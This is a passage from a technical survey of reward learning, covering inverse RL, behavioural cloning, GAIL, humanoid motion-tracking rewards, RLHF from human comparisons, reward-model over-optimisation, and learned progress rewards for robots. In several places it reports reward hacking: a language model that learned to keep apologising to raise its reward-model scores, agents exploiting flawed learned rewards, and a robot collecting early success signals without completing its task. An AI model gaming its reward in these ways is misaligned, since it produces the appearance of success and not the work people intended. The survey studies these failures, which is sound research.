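- **Potential-based shaping**, which changes the return of every path from the same start by the same amount. In the route formula, that amount multiplies the numerator and $Z(\theta)$ alike and cancels.
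- **Moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action** while keeping the average the same. In the corridor, no expert's behaviour could distinguish a coin flip of +1 or -1 from a steady reward of 0.

An expert who always acts optimally reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes doesn't, because the same actions can be optimal under many different rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, would not change what the optimal expert does. The drivers' occasional three-turn trips show how much they dislike left turns. If they had always taken the one-turn route, we could infer only that they dislike them.

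All the rewards that fit an expert's demonstrations have the same optimal policies in the environment where the expert gave them, so it doesn't matter which one the agent learns if it will work there. The choice can matter a great deal if the environment changes. Suppose an expert chooses to cross a bridge that gives way one time in ten. The true reward is 2 for getting across and -10 for falling, which averages 0.8, and staying put earns 0. A learned reward of 0.8 for either outcome explains the choice equally well. If the bridge later gives way half the time, the true reward for crossing averages -4, but an agent using the learned reward would still cross.

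Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can assign any average value to an action. The data alone therefore can't guarantee that a reward learned in simulation will suit a real robot, even if the simulation is only slightly wrong.

More varied demonstrations can rule out more rewards. For example, an expert who refuses to cross the weaker bridge rules out the reward of 0.8 for falling. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. A second discount factor helps because the shaping formula includes the discount factor, so a shaping term that doesn't affect behaviour under one factor can affect it under another. Another line of work, which includes *Offline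 Inverse RL* by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, estimates the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations and postpones choosing one.

### Only some recovered rewards help with credit

Shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can still affect how fast an agent learns. Suppose an expert always takes the key in the corridor. A reward of 1 at the door explains this, and so does the same reward shaped with a potential of 1 for holding the key. An agent using one-step updates learns much faster from the shaped reward, but no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two rewards.

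The recovered reward can be sparse or dense, depending on the designer's features and penalties. Ng and Russell's penalty favours rewards that are nonzero in only a few states. The taxi model assigns a negative reward to every road segment, so its reward is dense.

Inverse reinforcement learning also has to solve part of the credit assignment problem before it can return a reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm trains a new policy for every set of reward weights it tries, and the algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues computes how often each road would be used under the current weights. Both could use a model of the environment. If a delayed reward keeps the learner from finding a good policy, the algorithm compares a poor policy with the expert's and may adjust the weights wrongly.

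### Copying the actions instead

**Behavioural cloning** does not use rewards. It trains the policy by supervised learning to choose the expert's action in each recorded state. Because the recording supplies a target action at every step, the method does not have to work out which actions led to a delayed outcome.

In behavioral cloning, small errors accumulate. A mistake can take the agent to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and cannot recover once it does. On average, it will be off course for 37 steps of a 100-step task and 114 steps of a 200-step task, so doubling the task's length roughly triples the number of steps spent off course. A policy that always recovered at the next step would be off course for an average of one step in 100. Ross and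 Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

One remedy is to let the learner act and then ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. Another is to learn a reward from the demonstrations and train the agent on it, so that the agent also learns from its own mistakes. On a 128 by 128 grid, Abbeel and Ng's reward-learning method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while an agent that copied the expert in familiar states and moved at random elsewhere needed far more.

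### A classifier as the reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), usually called GAIL, drops the separate search for a reward function. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. If $D(s,a)$ is the classifier's probability that a step came from the expert, the reward is

$$r(s,a) = -\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)$$

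Training alternates between updating the classifier and the policy. When the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrations, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and every step earns the same reward of 0.69.

Suppose the expert in the corridor always takes the key and the agent takes it half the time. With equal numbers of expert and agent episodes, two-thirds of the examples of taking the key come from the expert. The best classifier therefore gives $D = 2/3$ for taking the key and 0 for skipping it, so the rewards are 1.10 and 0, respectively. The agent receives the reward at the same step as the action, and the coin flips do not affect it.

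However, the classifier can't distinguish the expert's useful habits from irrelevant ones. If the expert always led with the left foot, GAIL would reward that too, although it does nothing to open the door. The classifier's score is also a poor reward to reuse later, because it changes with the policy and ends up the same for every step. Because the score is never negative, it can also favour longer episodes, as the survival bonuses described earlier do.

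For robots, a habit is sometimes exactly what the designer wants. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP: Adversarial Motion Priors for Stylized Physics-Based Character Control*, combine a classifier's score with an ordinary task reward:

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\, r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{style}}\, r_{\text{style}}$$

The classifier compares pairs of consecutive states with recorded motion, so it needs no record of the actions. The task reward can be for reaching a certain speed, while the style reward is for a natural gait. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) used this method on a real four-legged robot in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. They replaced many hand-written reward terms for walking with a style reward learned from a few seconds of a German Shepherd's recorded movement.

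### Tracking a recorded motion

Motion tracking is stricter because the robot must reproduce a particular recording moment by moment. Behavioural cloning cannot do this from human recordings, which contain a person's poses but no motor commands for a robot, so reinforcement learning has to find the commands.

Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, trained humanoid robots to sprint, turn cartwheels and do spinning jumps. At every step, their program measures how far the robot's body parts are from the recording in position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. The tracking reward is

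$$r_{\text{task}} = \sum_{\chi} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar e_\chi}{\sigma_\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\bar e_\chi$ is the mean squared error in each of the four quantities and $\sigma_\chi$ is a typical error. Perfect tracking earns 4 per step, and an error of typical size cuts its term from 1 to 0.37. Three penalties cover joint limits, abrupt commands and collisions between parts of the robot's own body.

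This reward is dense, with a target for every instant, so a bad take-off lowers the robot's reward well before it lands. The recording also helps with exploration because episodes can start at any point in it, so the robot can practise landing before it has learned to jump. The program starts episodes more often just before the points where the robot tends to fail, assuming that the cause comes shortly before the failure. That assumption is more reasonable for a fall than for a task where an agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door.

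Liao and colleagues shifted the target poses to the robot's current position and heading, while keeping their recorded height, so that a robot pushed sideways would not leap back to its original path. Seo and colleagues adopted the same reward structure and trained a real humanoid to complete a dance lasting more than two minutes.

### Why clean recordings need fewer reward terms

Humans and robots differ in shape, so a program must first convert the recording to fit the robot's body, a step called retargeting. Simple methods match key points such as hands and feet, and often make the feet slide along the floor or the hands sink into a box. The tracking reward then encourages the robot to slide its feet. Engineers have compensated by adding reward terms for slipping, contact and time in the air, but these conflict with the tracking terms and need careful tuning.

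*OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) corrects the recording instead. It connects points on the body, the object and the ground in a mesh, then finds the robot pose that distorts the mesh least in each frame. The pose must also keep planted feet still, stay within the joint and speed limits, and not pass through anything. The robot can then learn from five reward terms: body tracking, object tracking and the three penalties from BeyondMimic. A real humanoid trained with these terms carried a 4.6-kilogram chair to a platform, climbed onto it, jumped off and rolled.

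The five reward terms would be nine if each measurement were counted separately, since "body tracking" combines four and "object tracking" combines two. That is still fewer than the 20 or more terms in older walking rewards, but the larger saving is in tuning, because Yang and colleagues reused BeyondMimic's weights unchanged.

They also trained policies with identical settings on recordings from other retargeting methods:

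| Retargeting method | Time with bodies overlapping, object tasks | Success, object tasks | Success, terrain tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniRetarget | 0% | 82% | 95% |
| PHC | 68% | 71% | 53% |
| GMR | 83% | 51% | 79% |
| VideoMimic | 60% | 4% | 52% |

The results are good evidence that a reward with few terms needs clean recordings. They are weaker evidence that cleaning the recordings works better than adding terms, because the rival methods lacked the extra terms engineers would normally add. For movements on flat ground without objects, policies trained on an existing dataset with slight foot sliding also succeeded every time, so clean data seems to matter most when the robot has to touch things.

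Tracking a demonstration closely can also be a mistake. In a backflip off a wall, a person's foot bends to keep its grip, but the robot's foot is rigid and has to meet the wall at a different angle. Yang and colleagues removed the reward term for foot orientation and allowed larger tracking errors before ending an episode. The robot then completed the flip in all five real-world attempts.

### Where demonstrations run out

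A tracking policy learns little beyond how to follow its recording. OmniRetarget's policies do not observe the box they are lifting, so they depend on the recording to put their hands in the right place. When the researchers varied the box's size and position during training without changing the recording, the policies struggled to explore far from the original movement. Generating a new recording for each variation worked much better. The success rate was 79% across the enlarged set of motions, compared with 82% on the original motions. Later projects use far more data. *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, cites a 1,000-hour motion dataset.

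BeyondMimic handles new tasks by training a single model on the behaviour of its tracking policies. The model generates future states and actions together, and a simple cost function steers it while the robot is operating, for example towards a waypoint or away from an obstacle. The designer still has to specify each goal, but doesn't have to retrain the robot for it.

People cannot demonstrate some tasks, such as adjusting a tokamak's magnets as fast as the DIII-D controller does. A demonstration can also limit how well an agent learns to perform. GAIL and motion tracking reward an agent for resembling the demonstration, so an agent that found a better way to do the task would lose reward. BeyondMimic and OmniRetarget measure how well robots follow human movements but do not test whether a robot can outdo the person.

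An agent that maximises a recovered reward can in principle outperform the demonstrators. The drivers in the route example averaged 1.4 left turns, but a planner that maximises the learned reward always takes the one-turn route. The planner does better by the drivers' own standard if their three-turn trips were mistakes, but worse if they took the longer route to avoid a school that the features don't include. If it is known which features are desirable, an algorithm can also look for a policy that improves on the expert in all of them.

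Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested a more general approach in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They ranked a set of mediocre demonstrations and trained a reward model to give higher total reward to the better ones. On Atari games and simulated robots, agents trained on this reward often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. Unlike a single demonstration, a ranking shows which changes are improvements. Ranking is also easier for people than demonstrating. As The Gradient points out, someone who could never work out the motor commands for a simulated runner can easily see whether it is running correctly.

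## Learning rewards from human comparisons

People can also judge behaviour that nobody has demonstrated. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a reward model, a neural network that outputs a reward, and the agent learned from that reward.

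### Fitting a reward to choices

The reward model $\hat r$ gives every step a number. To predict a choice, the program adds up the numbers in each clip $\sigma$ and applies the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952 that works much like chess ratings:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

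Suppose the model assigns rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the three steps of one clip, and 0, 0.1 and -0.1 to the three steps of another. The sums are 1 and 0, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73. The loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if they pick the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

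If the person picks the first clip, the gradient raises the rewards of all three of its steps by the same amount, proportional to $1 - 0.73 = 0.27$, and lowers those of the other clip equally. A single comparison therefore doesn't show which step mattered. The network has to learn that from many clips in which similar steps occur in different combinations. Return decomposition has the same problem, but it learns from returns instead of choices.

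### The first results

Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the Atari agents improved substantially on most games, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels came from a single run, so small differences mean little. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

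In some cases the learned reward worked better than the true one or than labels computed from it:

- **Robotics tasks with computed labels.** With 1,400 comparisons in which a program always chose the clip with more true reward, agents did slightly better than with the true reward itself. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before high reward.
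- **Ant, a four-legged robot.** Human labels worked much better than computed ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.
- **Enduro, a racing game.** An agent exploring at random seldom passes another car. People tended to prefer clips with any progress towards passing, and the agent beat one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm.

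In Ant and Enduro, people's choices provided a shaping reward. The computed labels included no such shaping, so any improvement from training on them must have come from how the network generalised.

The method needs comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies.

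### What a choice expresses

The formula assumes that people choose according to the **partial return**, the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. They call this shortfall the **regret** of the clip:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

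Their model puts minus the regret into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the summed reward. The two accounts predict different choices in the corridor with the key, ignoring the coin flips and discounting:

| Clips to compare | Partial returns | Regrets |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the key, or skipping it | 0 and 0, no preference | 0 and 1, prefer taking it |
| Last step with the key, or without it | 1 and 0, prefer the key | 0 and 0, no preference |

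Partial return assigns the credit to what happens at the door, while regret assigns it to the choice of whether to take the key. Regret is also unaffected by luck, whereas partial return would be higher for a clip with several lucky coin flips. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar task.

To test the two accounts, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid and collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. The regret model typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing (average losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Rewards learned under either assumption led to near-optimal play when the set of comparisons was large, but the regret model succeeded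 more often when it was small.

The wording of the question also affects people's choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked some people which path had "better immediate outcomes" and others which reflected "better decision-making". The first question moved choices significantly towards partial return. The second had no significant effect on how well regret fitted people's choices, perhaps because untrained people's choices already fitted it fairly well. Each group had only nine people, but training people to calculate either quantity had clear effects in the same game. Designers can therefore partly choose what the comparisons measure.

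### When the learned reward is an advantage

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the case where people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by partial return. The program looks for a function whose sums over clips explain the choices. A clip's negative regret is the sum of the optimal advantages of its steps, so the function the program finds approximates $A^*$. In the corridor, this function is 0 for taking the key, -1 for skipping it and 0 for every later step, including the last.

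An agent trained on this function receives the same reward as it would under potential-based shaping with the ideal potential $V^*$. The best policies therefore stay the same, and the agent can find them by maximizing immediate reward, whatever the discount factor. In 100 small grid worlds, Q-learning was faster with the learned function than with the true reward. These tests used 100,000 noiseless, computer-generated choices, which is far more and far cleaner data than people would normally provide.

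The benefit depends on the best action in every state scoring close to 0, and comparisons between clips of equal length cannot ensure this. Adding a constant $c$ to the score of every step changes both clips' totals equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. Suppose every move in a grid world gives a reward of -1. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of -2, so going forward and back earns $2c - 2$ after the shift. If $c$ is greater than 1, an agent without discounting can earn more by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If every loop instead has a negative total reward, the agent will try to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going.

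Knox and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on the learned function with choosing the action it scored highest. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, the better method could be predicted from whether the best loop gained or lost reward. Adding steps after the end of an episode to the clips, with their reward fixed at zero, moved the best scores closer to 0 but did not remove the problem. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by making all episodes the same length.

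Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a more serious failure. They assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, an account proposed in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). If the comparisons show single steps from the same starting state, a reward model that scores only states learns the value function instead of the reward. The agent can then earn the learned reward repeatedly by staying in a state that is valuable only because it leads somewhere better.

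Their example has an ordinary state worth 0, a stepping stone worth -1 and a goal worth $M$. The agent reaches the stepping stone from the ordinary state with a small probability $\varepsilon$ per step, and it returns to the ordinary state after the goal. With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, repeatedly going to the goal earns an average of 0.97 per step. If the learned reward gives the stepping stone 5 instead of -1, staying there appears to earn 5 per step, while going to the goal appears to earn about 1. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone and earns a true reward of -1 per step, the lowest possible average.

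This does not contradict the result about advantages. Both accounts predict the same choices when the two clips start from the same state and there is no randomness. To represent staying on the stepping stone as a mistake, a model must score actions, not only states. The failure is most likely when the agent can seldom return to the goal but can easily stay near it. Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with learned rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key.

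Some methods learn from human comparisons without learning a separate reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes contrastive preference learning, which uses the link between the optimal advantage and the optimal policy to train a policy directly on the choices. *SP3O* (2026) also learns directly from comparisons of clips, using a model of preferences that falls between partial return and regret.

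### From clips to written answers

When researchers applied the method to language models, they replaced clips with whole written answers. A person compares two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each answer a single score. If an answer counts as one action, each comparison covers only one step, so the choice between partial return and regret matters much less. Knox and colleagues point out that these systems maximise the score of the current answer as if the discount factor were 0, even in a conversation with many turns. This is correct if the score is an optimal advantage, but hard to justify if it is a reward.

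The credit assignment problem then reappears within each answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual set-up, every token receives a reward of 0 except the last, which receives the reward model's score. The reward learned from comparisons is therefore an outcome reward, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of about 500 tokens contributed to it.

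*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that PPO, the standard algorithm, uses a learned value function to assign credit to individual tokens, and that researchers still debate how accurate this function is. With generalised advantage estimation and $\lambda = 0.95$, a prediction error at the last of 500 tokens contributes to the first token's credit with a weight of about $10^{-11}$. The credit for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from nearby changes in the predicted score, much as in RUDDER. If the predicted score does not change at a crucial sentence, that sentence gets little credit.

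Zhang surveys alternatives, including these two:

- **Monte Carlo estimates** replace the learned prediction with samples. The program generates several continuations of a partial answer and averages their scores. If the average is 0.6 before a sentence and 0.9 after it, the sentence gets a credit of 0.3. Checking ten points in an answer with eight continuations each means writing 80 extra answers.
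- **Shapley values**, which Li and colleagues used to credit the actions in an episode, can also divide the score among the parts of an answer. This can require the reward model to score texts with missing parts, which may be unlike anything people compared.

A reward model could also score every token and be trained so that the sum of the scores predicts which answer people prefer, as Christiano and colleagues did with the steps of a clip. But each comparison would then raise the scores of all tokens in the preferred answer equally, including those in irrelevant phrases. All 56 core methods in Zhang's survey concern reasoning, agents or groups of agents, where a program can often check the result, so there is less evidence about how to divide a preference score among tokens.

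Even a reward model that scores whole answers can reward the wrong feature. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept apologising because this raised its scores, and training collapsed.

### Over-optimisation

Training too hard on an imperfect reward model can make the results worse, even while the reward model's scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of the pairs, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

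They expressed the amount of optimisation as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

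The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two formulas. In the first, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

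Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later studies found similar curves with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model does not eliminate overoptimization. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied rewards based on written grading criteria. In a medical test, the proxy score rose to 72%, while the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower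 by step 600.

An imperfect reward model does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Errors do harm when optimisation favours the answers that the proxy overrates most.

New comparisons can correct some of these errors, as they did in Pong. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains get smaller each time.

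### The cost of labels

In 2017, people took about five hours to make 5,000 comparisons of short clips. Christiano and colleagues priced that time at $36, using the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, because the reward model scored the rest. Long answers take more time to compare. At two minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take more than 3,300 hours.

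More labels also bring diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy. Their theory treats training as choosing the best of many answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution. The expected best of $M$ such answers grows only with $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the comparisons cannot help the policy choose among answers they never covered. If $K$ is not the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the improvement by only about a quarter. The formula also implies that designers should let the policy move further from its starting point as they collect more comparisons, with $K$ growing in proportion to $\log M$.

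A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied all the labels in the experiments, up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The formula fitted well for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with and without noise in the labels. Using a model as the judge makes experiments of this size affordable, but it also makes that model's scores correct by definition. The results therefore measure how well a proxy matches the judge, and they would not reveal differences between the judge's scores and people's preferences.

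## Success checks and learned progress scores in robot learning

Many robot tasks have an outcome that a simulator, a sensor or a person can check, so nobody has to compare video clips to define success. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) describes a recent shift towards using that check as the whole reward. In this approach, researchers pretrain a policy on demonstrations, then improve it by reinforcement learning with a sparse reward for success. The simulated walking robots described earlier learned from scratch and needed many more reward terms.

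### Why pretraining makes a sparse reward workable

Suppose a robot must get all ten stages of a task right. A policy with a 10% chance at each stage succeeds once in ten billion attempts, so a sparse reward gives it nothing to learn from. If pretraining has raised the chance to 99% at nine of the stages and 40% at the tenth, the policy succeeds in 37% of attempts, so ten attempts yield about four successes to compare with six failures.

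Credit assignment is also easier, because most of the difference between success and failure now comes from one stage. If training raises that stage to 99% as well, the overall success rate rises to 90%.

Pretraining also improves exploration. An untrained policy that varies its motor commands at random mostly twitches. Many robot policies generate movements by transforming random noise, and after pretraining, different noise produces different movements of the kind people demonstrated, such as grasps from different angles.

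### A success condition and two penalties

Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) directly use this property in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*. Their method, SCORE, freezes the pretrained policy and trains a second, smaller policy to choose the noise and a small correction to the resulting movement. Training takes place in a simulated copy of the real scene.

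The reward for each task is its success condition. Two small penalties, on joint speed and on abrupt changes of action, are the same for every task. The one exception is placing a plate in a rack, which also has a reward for moving the arm back to its starting position. The researchers tested the policies on a real arm with a four-fingered hand, with 8 to 24 trials per task:

| Task | Success condition | Before | After |
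|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a bottle | Bottle at a height of 25 cm | 92% | 100% |
| Pinch a cube | Cube at a height of 20 cm | 30% | 100% |
| Pick up a credit card | Card 18 cm above its start | 10% | 80% |
| Pour a ball | Ball inside the large cup | 11% | 89% |
| Push a ball | Ball inside the goal | 13% | 60% |
| Average of all eight tasks | | 38% | 90% |

The best competing method averaged 60%. SCORE also finished tasks in 37% fewer steps than the pretrained policy, although the reward had no terms for grasping, approach or finger position.

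The pretrained policy partly replaced such terms, because SCORE could not stray far from the movements in real demonstrations. When the researchers instead let reinforcement learning change the policy freely, it succeeded in 62% of simulated attempts but only 18% of real ones, worse than before training. In the ball-pushing task, it learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, which worked only because of the simulator's contact physics.

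For the same reason, SCORE depends on what the demonstrations cover. Before training with SCORE, a policy pretrained with 40 added demonstrations of a person missing or dropping the cube and trying again did no better than one pretrained with 40 added clean grasps. After training with SCORE, the policy with the retries succeeded every time, while the other succeeded 40% of the time. A policy pretrained on grasping cups never learned to pinch a carrot, because it had no pinching movement to select.

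Training can work even if a policy rarely succeeds at the start, provided simulation takes little compute. In SCORE's simulated scenes, which varied more than the real ones, the pretrained policies succeeded in only 1.8% of attempts on average, with a reported rate of 0.0% on four tasks. SCORE ran thousands of simulated robots in parallel, which could produce rare successes that a single real robot would probably miss.

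### Process rewards from successes and failures

A real robot has far fewer attempts, and there a success signal alone often fails. In the experiments of Tsao and colleagues on a real arm, it produced no improvement on two of three tasks. Their remedy, **success visitation matching**, learns a process reward from the robot's own results. It sorts past episodes into successes and failures, then rewards the robot for steps that are more common in the successes:

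$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{outcome}}(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the frequencies of a state and action among successful and failed episodes, $\lambda$ is a weight, and the clipping keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. For a step that occurs in 60% of successes and 20% of failures, the logarithm is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. With camera images almost no state occurs twice, so the program trains a classifier to distinguish steps in successful episodes from steps in failed ones. If the classifier estimates a probability $f$ that a step came from a success, $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$ replaces the logarithm above.

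In the corridor with the key, every success includes taking the key and no failure does, so the robot receives the largest possible bonus as soon as it takes the key. If the robot always leads with its left foot, it gets no bonus for doing so, because the habit is equally common in successes and failures. GAIL, which compares an expert's steps with the agent's, could reward that habit.

Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the outcome reward if the same action in the same state always has the same result. This condition guarantees that a robot that has succeeded once from a state can do so again, which the proof relies on. In a random environment, one lucky success could make a bad state look promising.

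They tested the method with several reinforcement learning algorithms:

| Tasks | With success visitation matching | With the outcome reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 simulated kitchen tasks (LIBERO) | Over 80% success | Slower, or lower final success |
| 3 simulated pick-and-place tasks (RoboCasa) | About 90% success | No improvement |
| 3 tasks on a real arm | Over 80% success | No improvement on two |
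| 4 LIBERO tasks with $\pi_0$, a general robot policy | 90% success | Took about twice as many steps to reach 90% |

On LIBERO, the method also beat a novelty bonus, a reward model fitted to the ranking of episodes, and progress estimates from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general vision-language model. The method beat a version of GAIL whose positive examples were a fixed set of the pretrained policy's successes, which suggests that adding new successes during training matters. It did no better than ordinary GAIL on two simple tasks where the robot learned from scratch with 200 successful demonstrations.

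The failures were also useful, since learning slowed when the researchers replaced some failed episodes in the comparison group with successful ones. Like return redistribution, the method needs at least one success before it can reward progress towards another.

### Progress scores from images

A reward model pretrained on many tasks can score progress before the robot's first success. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 models that score robot behaviour. A common training method uses videos of successful demonstrations. It labels frame $t$ of a $T$-frame video with $t/T$ and trains a vision-language model to predict this label from the images and a written instruction.

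The labels require no manual annotation, but they assume that progress always rises with time. A model can fit them by estimating how long the robot has been moving, without detecting whether the object has moved. To prevent this, developers shuffle the frames, hide their positions in the video, or play sections backwards with falling labels. Other models compare images from before and after a movement and output the change in progress. Developers can also use a video model to generate a video of the task going well, then score the robot by how closely its camera images match that video.

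The way the score enters the reward matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose that a robot reaches its target 20 steps into a 100-step episode, where the model gives a score of 0.9. Finishing takes one more step, raises the score to 1, ends the episode and earns a task reward of 1. The table compares finishing with hovering beside the target for the remaining 80 steps, without discounting:

| Reward added to the task reward | Hovering | Finishing |
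|---|---|---|
| The score at every step | 72 | 2 |
| The score divided by the episode length | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| The change in the score | 0 | 1.1 |
| The change in a potential that ends at zero | -0.9 | 0.1 |

With the first reward, the robot would never finish. With the second, finishing is better if success is certain. But if a failed attempt ends the episode, the robot should try only when its chance of success is above about 71%. In the last row, finishing is better by exactly the task reward of 1, so the score does not affect the decision.

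### Training on synthesised failures

Videos of successful attempts contain few examples of failure. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) produces failures deliberately in a simulator. Its program divides a pick-and-place task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then disturbs one of these phases. It shifts the grasp so that the gripper misses the object, turns off collision avoidance, or rotates the gripper until the object falls. The progress label rises until the mishap and then decays. If the robot recovers, the label rises again.

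The researchers combined 12,481 of these simulated episodes with about 14,000 from existing datasets to train DenseReward, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that outputs a progress score and names the type of failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error on test episodes was 0.08, compared with 0.13 for a version trained without failures and 0.23 for RoboReward-8B, an existing robot reward model. The test labels follow the rules that DenseReward learned, which gives it an advantage over RoboReward. DenseReward's error was much larger, at 0.26, on episodes from DROID, a dataset of real robots.

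The evidence that these scores improve policies is weaker. On a real arm, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$ with a reward of -1 plus the score at each step, and compared the result with the same algorithm without the score. The success rate at stacking cups was 80% with the score and 60% without it, and at putting a ball in a basket it was 70% with the score and 40% without it. With ten trials per policy, the differences are only two and three successes, which could easily be due to chance. In simulation, they divided the score by the episode length, as in the second row of the table, and describe the results as "competitive or improved" compared with the sparse reward.

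### Scenes that look nearly finished

The most harmful errors are failures scored as successes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot that had to assemble a nut. The vision-language model often signalled success too early, and the robot learned to collect this reward without ever completing the task.

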